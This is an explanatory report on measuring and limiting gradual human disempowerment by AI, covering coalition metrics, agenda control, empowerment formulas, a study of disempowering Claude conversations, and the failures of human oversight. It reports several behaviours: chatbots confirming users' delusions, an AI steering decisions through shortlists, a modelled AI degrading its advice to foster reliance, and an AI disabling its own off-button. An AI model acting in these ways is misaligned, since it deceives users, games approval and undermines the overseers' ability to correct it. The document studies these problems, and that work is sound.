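In a committee of five that decides yes-or-no questions by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. If an organisation replaces the members with AI systems one at a time and keeps the rule, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same but their composition changes.

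| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Average number of people per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

With two AI members, the three people can still pass a motion alone, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the people can no longer pass a motion alone, but the AI systems can. RAND expects the metrics to help detect "nonlinear acceleration" in the loss of agency, but whether it appears here depends on which column is plotted. The average number of people falls by 0.6 with every replacement, while the number of all-human coalitions drops from ten to four with the first replacement.

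The table illustrates what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain a say. They also describe human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people decide. If two members of an all-human committee of five retire and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can settle a question. Every coalition is still human, but the smallest one that can decide has shrunk from three people to two. Their third route is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people see.

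Counting seats can understate how much power AI members have. Suppose the committee's two AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike. They can then pass a motion with the support of any one of the three people, while the people can outvote them only if all three agree. If the pair counts as one voter with two votes, there are four minimal coalitions instead of ten, and the pair belongs to three of them.

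Political scientists have long had indices for this kind of imbalance. The standard one is the Shapley–Shubik index, which analysts also use to study corporate control, according to *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026). It measures how often each voter turns a coalition from losing to winning when voters join one at a time, in every possible order. The AI pair does so whenever it joins second or third out of four, which is half the time, so its two seats out of five give it 50% of the power. The Deegan–Packel index, which considers only minimal coalitions and divides each one equally among its members, gives the pair 37.5%. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), which extends the Felsenthal index to voters who have agreed to act together, acknowledges that no single index suits every decision process.

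It can also be unclear what counts as an AI member. An AI delegate that votes exactly as a residents' association instructs would be counted as AI, although people determine its vote, and a human member who reads out whatever an AI system recommends would be counted as human. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models deployed AI systems as social choice functions, which are rules that turn people's preferences into an outcome. An auditor using that approach could ask whose preferences, had they been different, would have changed the AI member's vote. If the answer is a few employees of the company that trained it, the all-AI coalition is in effect a small group of people.

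### When AI only drafts the shortlist

In the next version of the example, the committee again has five human members, and an AI system only prepares the agenda. The committee must decide whether an empty building becomes a library, a clinic or a sports hall. Two members rank the library first, the clinic second and the hall third. Two others rank the clinic first, the hall second and the library third. The fifth ranks the hall first, the library second and the clinic third. The AI system gives them a shortlist of two options.

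| Shortlist | Vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Library, clinic | 3–2 | Library |
| Clinic, sports hall | 4–1 | Clinic |
| Sports hall, library | 3–2 | Sports hall |

The AI system can produce any of the three results by choosing which proposal to leave out, and a genuine majority supports each result. The committee's ten minimal coalitions stay the same in every case, and all their members are human. More crudely, the system could omit a fourth proposal that all five members would have preferred.

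Moon and Boudreaux regard this as a serious problem and recommend benchmarks for detecting it. Boudreaux told RAND that once AI has shaped all the options people see, "humans would no longer be in charge". But RAND's summary of the model gives no rule for including a shortlist in the coalition counts, and a committee's votes alone don't show which options it never saw.

One fix would be to count the drafting step as well as the vote. Turning the building into a library then requires three committee votes and an AI system that puts the library on the list of proposals. Each of the ten minimal coalitions has four members, made up of three committee members and the AI system. This measure shows the AI system's role, but it would give the system the same power even if a strict rule determined which proposals it listed.

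*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) provides a finer measure, a person's *menu*, which is the set of outcomes they could bring about by changing their stated preferences while everyone else's stay the same. In a yes-or-no vote, someone whose vote can change the result has a menu of two outcomes, and anyone else has a menu of one. In the building example, no committee member ever has more than two proposals on their menu, whereas an AI drafter that knows the members' rankings has all three.

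Their theory covers only procedures in which nobody can gain by misstating their preferences. If the AI system picks the shortlist after reading the members' rankings, a member might gain by submitting a false ranking, so the results would not directly apply.

People can also decide which options an AI system may choose from. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies how a group could derive "collective consent" from its members' individual consent, by agreeing which options are acceptable and excluding only the indefensible ones. For example, operators of an automated energy grid decide which actions the system may take without human approval. The system then makes the final choice, so an auditor assessing human influence should look at who approved the list of permitted actions.

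### The end point, and whether people could return from it

The RAND model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In the notation of *Graph Aggregation* (2016), the winning coalitions are then exactly *C\** and every larger set that contains it. The members of *C\** get their way whenever they all agree, and no choice can be made without all of them.

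This defines concentrated power, which people could hold. A human dictator meets the definition, and so does a committee of five people that acts only unanimously, because its only minimal coalition is all five members. A committee of five AI systems that decides by majority does not meet it, because it has ten minimal coalitions. Someone watching only for the end state could therefore miss complete automation, and would need the composition metric to notice it.

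A single minimal coalition can also arise without any AI. Kenneth Arrow proved that a finite group ranking three or more options must have a dictator if its procedure always gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options without regard to the others. Kirman and Sondermann later explained this result by showing that, under Arrow's conditions, all the decisive coalitions in a finite group share one member, who is decisive alone. The majority committee has no such member, but its preferences are inconsistent. It prefers the library to the clinic, the clinic to the hall, and the hall to the library.

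People can also lose control while making every decision themselves. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* defines disempowerment more broadly, to include nations stuck in an arms race that none of them wanted. If human leaders approve each new weapon, coalition counts would still show full human control.

The existence of an end state does not show that a society would reach it or be unable to leave it. RAND says only that shifts in power "could become irreversible", and that "several theories" suggest people might lose the skills and institutions they need to recover. However, *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary in The Washington Stand, an outlet of the conservative Christian Family Research Council, presented permanence as RAND's "most sobering finding".

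Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons to expect that a shift of power to AI would be irreversible. The AI systems in control would have to decide to return power, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be expensive and complicated. These claims are plausible, but counting coalitions doesn't establish them.

Proving that a loss of power is permanent requires a model with rules for how power is transferred. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies groups that can vote to replace their own voting rule. Each member wants the best chance of being on the winning side. Suppose five members decide by majority, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose any motion, independently of the others. Each member then wins about 69% of the time. If three of them became an inner committee that decided by majority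 among themselves, those three would win 75% of the time and the two outsiders 50%. The three would therefore vote for the change, and their votes would be enough to pass it.

Gafni proves that under these beliefs, if indifferent members may vote either way, only dictatorship is stable and every other rule can lead to it. If indifferent members always support the existing rule, at least one other rule is also stable. Almost any voting rule of interest would also stay in place under some set of shared beliefs. Members in the model never look more than one change ahead, though real people sometimes do. Whether a rule lasts therefore depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions, even when the rules for how power moves are explicit.

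*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a mechanism closer to Boudreaux's point about expertise. When people learn for themselves, they also add to a stock of general knowledge that everyone draws on. Good AI advice gives them less reason to learn. According to the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and there can be a tipping point in the stock of general knowledge. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that researchers could track how much people still learn for themselves, alongside coalitions.

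### Measuring what one person can bring about

The formal measures of power over many goals apply to a single agent, human or artificial, unlike coalition counts. Klyubin and colleagues introduced *empowerment* in 2005, defined as the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the future state of its environment. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines a related quantity, POWER, using the average value an agent could obtain across many possible reward functions by acting optimally for each.

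*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a remote control with unexplained buttons, which is a problem for both measures. If a control panel has seven unlabelled buttons that each reliably produce a different result, and its owner can also press nothing, the owner has eight actions with eight distinct outcomes. The owner's empowerment is therefore log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and would be the same if the buttons were labelled.

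Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this by taking account of how people actually behave. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate *C(g)*, the probability that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. The person's power in bits is

log₂ Σ *C(g)*^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The parameter ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2.

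If the buttons have labels and delay is negligible, the owner can reach any of eight goals with certainty and has 3 bits of power. Without labels, the owner can still keep things as they are but has only a one-in-seven chance of getting any other particular result. Their power is then log₂(1 + 7 × (1/7)²), or about 0.19 bits.

This answers the objection only if the model of human behaviour is right. Someone who wrongly assumed that the owner had read a manual would still get 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing because convenient but inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking".

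Heitzig and Potham also propose that AI systems should pursue human power as an objective, which again raises the issue of agenda control. People make more mistakes when they have more options, so an AI system with this objective would limit the number of options and choose which ones to offer. If a person is eight times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, the formula gives an ideal menu of seven. Heitzig and Potham add that such a system would probably disable a button that could destroy it, and might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people attain their goals.

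A measure for a whole population also must specify how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Heitzig and Potham choose a formula that strongly protects the least powerful. With its inequality parameter set to 2, taking away one person's last bit of power outweighs any gain to three other people who started with one bit each.

The trade-off between people is easiest to see in simulations, where researchers can rerun the same situation with a different AI system. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment in small grid worlds, where the assistant could move boxes that blocked people's paths. They compared a bystander's empowerment under these assistants with the bystander's empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost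 empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds.

The damage depended heavily on the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more of it. The simulated people followed fixed patterns of behaviour, so a bystander could not learn to work around the assistant or complain about it. Still, the experiment shows how an AI system can help its own user and reduce someone else's influence without malicious intent.

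### What an audit would have to record

RAND recommends that researchers develop agency evaluations, which would test whether an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the available options. It also recommends that organisations and governments track the composition of these coalitions over time and test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping enough people with the necessary expertise.

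Boudreaux told RAND in June 2026 that work had begun on "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) already tests how well AI assistants support human agency, but how an assistant treats its user is little evidence of who makes the decisions in an institution. The same model might take meeting minutes for one ministry and have a vote in another, so an agency audit has to cover the institution as well as the model.

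RAND also wants policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a minimum would depend on its wording. Suppose a rule requires at least one person in every minimal coalition. A committee of five that needs four votes to act could then have three AI members, because they cannot pass anything alone. The two people could together block any motion, but they would need two AI votes to pass one. To protect people's power to act, the rule would have to require at least one coalition made up only of people.

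Coalition metrics are easiest to apply where software records every vote. Decentralised autonomous organisations, which manage blockchain systems, have voting rules written into their code. Gafni cites research showing that in four large ones, the top three or four token holders could together decide almost every vote, which is a measurement of minimal coalition size in real institutions. Another study found that the balance of voting power shifted shortly before the decision in more than 14% of motions, so an auditor would need data from the time of each vote.

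In a ministry, a grant might need a caseworker's assessment, a lawyer's approval and a director's signature. On paper, these three people form one minimal coalition, but if they all rubber-stamp an AI score, the AI system has effectively made the decision. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) writes that the US Department of Homeland Security has avoided classifying AI tools as high-risk by arguing that a person reviews their output, an argument Froude considers a fallacy.

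Governments do have some of the necessary data. The US Defense Department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the auditors who work for Congress. A list of uses is a reasonable starting point, but to apply the RAND metrics and detect agenda control, a ministry or firm would also need to record, for each important type of decision:

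- whose agreement the decision needed, and who could block it;
- which participants were AI systems, whether any were copies of the same model, and who gave them instructions;
- the full set of options, including any that an AI system removed or ranked too low for people to see;
- what the human decision-makers saw, how long they had, and what they changed.

Such records would also be useful outside research. Robles (2026), in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*, reports that a company has sued over a $450 million US Army contract, alleging that the Army used AI inappropriately in awarding it. Federal agencies are also using AI more in writing regulations, and Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, describes concerns that agencies' decisions will become harder to explain and defend. In both settings, a record of which options AI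 removed, and what officials did with the rest, would help a court establish who made the decision.

Even perfect records would not show what people would have chosen from a longer list. To find out, a ministry could give a second panel the same 50 cases with every option restored. If that panel chose an option missing from the AI shortlist in 15 cases, the shortlist might have changed up to 30% of the outcomes. Some of the difference could be ordinary disagreement between panels, so the ministry would need to give a third panel the full list and see how often it chose the same missing options. This test would be practical for grants and building sites, but not for decisions that soldiers must make in seconds. It would also miss any option that nobody had proposed.

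## What do records of AI use show about individuals?

An audit can record that an official approved a grant, but not whether AI had misled that official about the applicant. The largest study of how AI affects people's own judgment is *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic, with Douglas and Duvenaud. It analyzes about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025.

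The study concerns *situational disempowerment*, the state of a person whose beliefs are inaccurate, or whose value judgments or actions do not reflect their own values. In the study's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgment by pressuring them to put economic needs first when they care more about nature. Or it might distort their action if they ask it to draft a public comment and submit a text that misstates their position.

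Situational disempowerment is narrower than a loss of human influence. Someone who sees the world accurately and acts on their own values is not disempowered in this sense, even if nobody listens to them. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to understand the world or to act on their values, so a driver who relies on GPS and cannot navigate by the stars does not qualify. Deferring to someone else does not count by itself.

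Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, even though a good doctor uses it in the patient's interest.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

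The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying conversations without reading them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on each type of distortion. It also wrote summaries, which the software grouped into clusters so the researchers could study common patterns. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's account of the study.

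| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions across their life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

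Severe potential of each type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At the rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential.

The rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. It was roughly 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in those about society and culture or about health. (Anthropic's published chart shows slightly higher figures, including about 9.5% for relationships.) The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. That rate is low partly because the screening step treated purely technical work as irrelevant.

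The researchers also looked for four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in one in 1,200, severe dependence on it in one in 2,500, and extreme deference to it as an authority in one in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these conditions were more severe.

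In some of the worst clusters of conversations, users said they were being watched or followed, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" as they built ever larger theories. In others, users asked Claude to write complete messages to a partner or an ex, choose the emojis, and say how many hours to wait. Users mostly asked for this kind of help and rarely pushed back, so describing it as Claude manipulating reluctant people would be misleading.

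Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In another 0.018%, users regretted acting on Claude's advice, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted values. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

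The exact rates deserve little weight, however. To check the automated ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is adequate for sorting conversations roughly, but severe cases are so rare that small errors matter. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to 1% of the screened conversations, it would produce about 1,100 false alarms, nearly as many as the roughly 1,140 such cases the study found in total. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%. In a separate test, the screening step also wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

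### Is the problem growing?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in about 560,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations over the period, particularly after May 2025.

The increase coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. People also talked to Claude more about risky topics, but that can't fully explain the increase because the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more comfortable disclosing their problems, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have rated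 a conversation just to complain about one, which would make other conversations a larger share of the sample. *Who's in Charge?* does not determine which of these explanations is right.

### People liked the conversations that the study flagged

The most important result for anyone training AI models is that users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to rated conversations overall, where the share was about 80%. This held for all three types of distortion. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgment, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs of such cases. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

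These ratings don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. For more direct evidence of the effect on training, the researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible replies by how good people would find them. Developers use such scores as a reward when they train chatbots. This model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers used Opus to write 3,600 conversations that ended where a disempowering reply was possible, such as after a user asked what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model instructed to give them. They then sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, without that instruction, and used Opus to judge which ones supported disempowerment. Finally, they selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from a random group, and repeated this with larger groups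 to imitate stronger training.

Suppose 40% of the replies are disempowering and the preference model picks one reply from each group of four. A model that always ranked disempowering replies lowest would pick one only when all four were disempowering, about 3% of the time. A model that always ranked them highest would pick one 87% of the time, and a model whose rankings were unrelated to disempowerment would pick one 40% of the time. The real preference model was close to this last case. It did not amplify disempowerment, as the users' ratings might suggest it would, but it did not reliably discourage it either.

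Some of the replies that counted as disempowering look harmless, though. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by the afternoon asks the AI to "just decide for me". In both of the replies shown, the AI tells the user to eat and then go back to their report. Many hungry people would prefer the reply that only gave instructions, and the preference model also scored it higher, at 0.838, although it counted as disempowering. The other reply, in which the AI added that the user knew their own situation better and asked what sounded more doable, scored −0.139.

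The researchers acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes graded replies with identical advice differently because only some included a phrase like "but you know best". The experiment therefore measures tone as well as disempowerment. Separate results for high-stakes cases would be more useful, because indifference to firm advice about lunch is much less worrying than indifference to confirming a delusion.

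### What one company's transcripts can't show

The study covers only Claude's consumer service, and other chatbots behave differently. *DelusionEval* (2026) compares models on behaviours linked to delusions. On one behaviour, "grand significance", GPT-5.4 scored 6.7, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 22.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5. Models from the same company can also differ widely. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions about a third as strongly as ChatGPT-4o. The two behaved similarly for the first few turns and diverged sharply in the second half of the conversations, so a short test could have missed the difference.

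A single transcript also can't show how months of use affect someone. Randomised trials are better suited to this, and some now exist. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The flattering AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. Those who had received AI help gave up more easily and did worse when they later worked without it.

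Neither trial directly measures whether people still act on their own values, which is much harder to test than mathematics because there are no correct answers to check against. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that most research on reliance uses tasks with a verifiable answer, and the effects of deferring to AI on personal questions remain unclear.

### From distorted conversations to a distorted society

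Sharma and colleagues suggest how these individual effects could add up to gradual disempowerment. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will compete with teams of people and AI. These teams' work might express human values less faithfully than the work of people alone, yet succeed because it is faster or better in other ways. A growing share of economically and culturally important work would then reflect values that people don't hold.

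The argument depends on the distortions being in the same direction. If 1,000 residents write their own comments about the forest, their mistakes will partly cancel out. If 900 of them use the same AI system, and it consistently gives jobs slightly more weight than they would, the planning authority will get a skewed picture of local opinion, even though every resident approved their own comment. As some evidence for this step, the study cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in the finished text.

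The Claude data offer little support for the rest of the argument. Disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships, where economic competition matters least. It appeared in about 3% of conversations on legal and government topics and 1.2% of those on business and finance. The study also didn't compare the output of human-AI teams with that of people working alone, or test which of the two succeeds.

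Later research on Claude conversations, including many about work, is more reassuring. Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups analyse data from April and May 2026. A Stanford lab found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in over half of the conversations it studied. However, people set the direction in nearly three-quarters and usually adapted what Claude produced. These figures rely on Claude's answers to the researchers' questions, and Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can lead to misleading categories without anyone noticing.

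People can also lose influence without any of these distortions, for example when an employer replaces its accountants with AI. So low rates of situational disempowerment would not show that people are keeping their influence over the economy.

### A model of growing reliance

The conversation study is a snapshot, so it can't show how disempowerment develops over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how reliance on an adviser could grow. The AI in the model can only give advice, but people can become dependent on advice even though they are free to ignore it. For example, someone who starts checking their driving directions less often because the directions are usually right may eventually be unable to find the way alone.

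In the model, ε (epsilon) is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η (eta) is how strongly the latest message encourages reliance and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. Someone who follows the advice 20% of the time, with η at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, will follow it 27% of the time in the next round. If nothing else changes, the figure approaches 67%.

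The AI tries to maximise the user's approval over time. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly worse one that makes the user more reliant. Oberman assumes that reliant users give higher ratings, so encouraging reliance lowers approval at first but raises it later. In the paper's numerical example, a message that encourages reliance lowers approval by 0.1 immediately and raises it by about 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, the gains over the 14 later rounds total 0.097, which is too little to make up for the initial loss. In a 16-round session they total 0.102, which is enough.

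The *disempowerment index* measures how much less a person can achieve than they could have at the start without the AI, judged by their original goals. It equals

displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit

Suppose a person could originally have achieved 100 points by those goals. After a year of the AI's advice, they are in a job and a city where they could achieve only 85 on their own, so the *displacement* is 15. They now rely on the AI so much that they could be sure of only 60 if it gave them the worst possible advice. The *channel loss* is the difference between 85 and 60, or 25. The AI actually gives good advice and they achieve 90, so the *benevolence credit* is the difference between 90 and 60, or 30. The index is 15 + 25 − 30, or 10. If an update made the AI's advice as bad as possible, the credit would disappear and the index would rise to 40.

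A safety check at launch would not prevent this, because reliance grows afterwards. A permanent cap on how often a person follows the AI's advice would limit the channel loss, and erasing the AI's memory often enough would remove the incentive to encourage reliance. Neither measure would reverse displacement that had already happened, and both would make the AI less useful. It is also unclear how anyone could enforce the cap.

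The model's central assumption, that reliance itself raises approval, needs testing. The Claude ratings are consistent with it but don't show that a reliant user would rate the same answer higher. The model also leaves out changes in what people want, the decline of unused skills, and people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

### Helping individual users

*Who's in Charge?* recommends training AI on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction, and suggests that an AI system that remembers a person's values might distort them less. But in Oberman's model, a long relationship is what makes encouraging reliance worthwhile. The recommendations are compatible with the model only if developers reward AI for how well users' lives go by the users' own standards, which is hard to measure, rather than for how much users approve of the AI over the years.

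Anthropic also recommends teaching people to notice when they are handing over their judgment. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes teaching this by exposing students to AI failures in a controlled setting, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. One student on Komissarov's course let AI design an entire application, which failed in a live demonstration. The student then designed the structure personally and used AI for individual functions. The course had 57 students and no control group, so it can't show that the method works. In research on misinformation, the effects of similar training weaken after about 13 days without a reminder. Komissarov also admits that the course does little about emotional attachment and dependence.

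Another approach is to show people how they use AI. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) describes a tool, announced on 9 July, that lets Claude users review up to a year of activity and consider whether it fits their goals. According to The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much*, the tool also suggests ways to use Claude more efficiently, which might increase reliance. It leaves out anything tied to a health integration and covers sensitive topics only in general terms, although Claude's users faced some of the highest risks in conversations about health and relationships. The tool may help people who already suspect that they ask Claude too much, but it is less likely to help someone who believes that Claude has uncovered a plot against them, because such people tended to be pleased with their conversations.

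## Would limits on AI in important institutions hold?

Some proposed responses to gradual disempowerment would restrict what companies, governments and AI systems are allowed to do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest oversight mandates, taxes and limits on ownership. They also suggest restricting AI autonomy in particular fields, keeping AI out of some markets, and encouraging cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous or unaccountable. Each of these measures would disadvantage some person or firm, who would then have a reason to get around it.

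### Requiring a person to check

An oversight mandate requires that someone can check, reject or stop what an AI system does. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. Developers must build them so that a person can understand the output, overrule it or switch the system off. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act exempts military systems and doesn't cover most of the corporate decisions discussed earlier, such as where to build a factory.

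The oversight duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the duties that the amendment moved to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

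One official reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The politicians also spoke of cutting burdens and protecting competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment only gave the EU more time.

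Proper human oversight of AI is expensive. Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a day with AI and must have its 20 reviewers check them all. Each reviewer would have 500 cases in an eight-hour day, or less than a minute per case. Allowing ten minutes per case would take more than 200 reviewers, and taxpayers would have to fund them or applicants would have to wait. The cheapest way to evade the requirement is to keep the 20 reviewers and let them approve decisions without properly checking them.

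*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, calls the general problem "unauditable authority". Existing oversight fails because of a combination of opaque systems, too many decisions to review and outsiders' lack of access.

### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Limits on AI in important institutions often don't hold. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

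In government, for example, Polish job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The software relied on a short questionnaire, and it is hard to believe that it was right about people's prospects more than 99% of the time, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the low override rate.

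*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers more encouraging evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were more likely to overrule a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, so they had their own evidence to check the score against, which a reviewer who sees only an AI system's summary does not have.

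Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Green thinks the policies can also do harm, because a nominal human check makes it easier for a government to justify using a bad system. Green instead proposes making agencies show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would be one way to do this, if a regulator made permission to use the system depend on the results.

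### Keeping AI out of certain decisions

A government can also forbid AI to make some decisions. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists can still use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Much of the burden falls on people who can't afford a human therapist or would wait months for one. Many of them can unintentionally get around the ban by telling their troubles to a general chatbot not marketed as a therapist. RAND's proposed minimum levels of human participation would impose a similar limit on governments and armed forces.

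The usual way to evade such a ban is to describe the AI system's decision as advice. Courts don't have to accept this. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, argued that it only calculated scores while banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't always escape the restriction by adding an employee at the end of the process. But someone still has to bring a case and prove how heavily the bank relied on the score.

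In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping citizens use online public services since January. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". According to Firstpost, ministries were to hand over the awarding of tenders to Diella step by step, but the government did not disclose how much people would oversee it.

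When Diella appeared on the screens in parliament, opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which still passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber (Fortune, 2025).

A person remained legally in charge. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree in which Rama "assumes responsibility" for Diella's functioning, and concludes that Diella is not really part of the government. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there is no public evidence of Diella deciding anything autonomously. In August 2026, nearly a year after the appointment, Diella was not yet evaluating tenders but would do so "eventually".

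A ban on AI ministers would therefore change little in Albania. The people who run the system are a more serious concern. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the scandal overshadowed Diella's first anniversary.

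The accusations concern the officials, not anything Diella produced. But if Albania moved all its tenders to one AI system, a corrupt official at the agency could influence every ministry's contracts. Rules for AI in government have to cover who can change the system's instructions, as well as what the system is allowed to decide.

### Property and legal personhood

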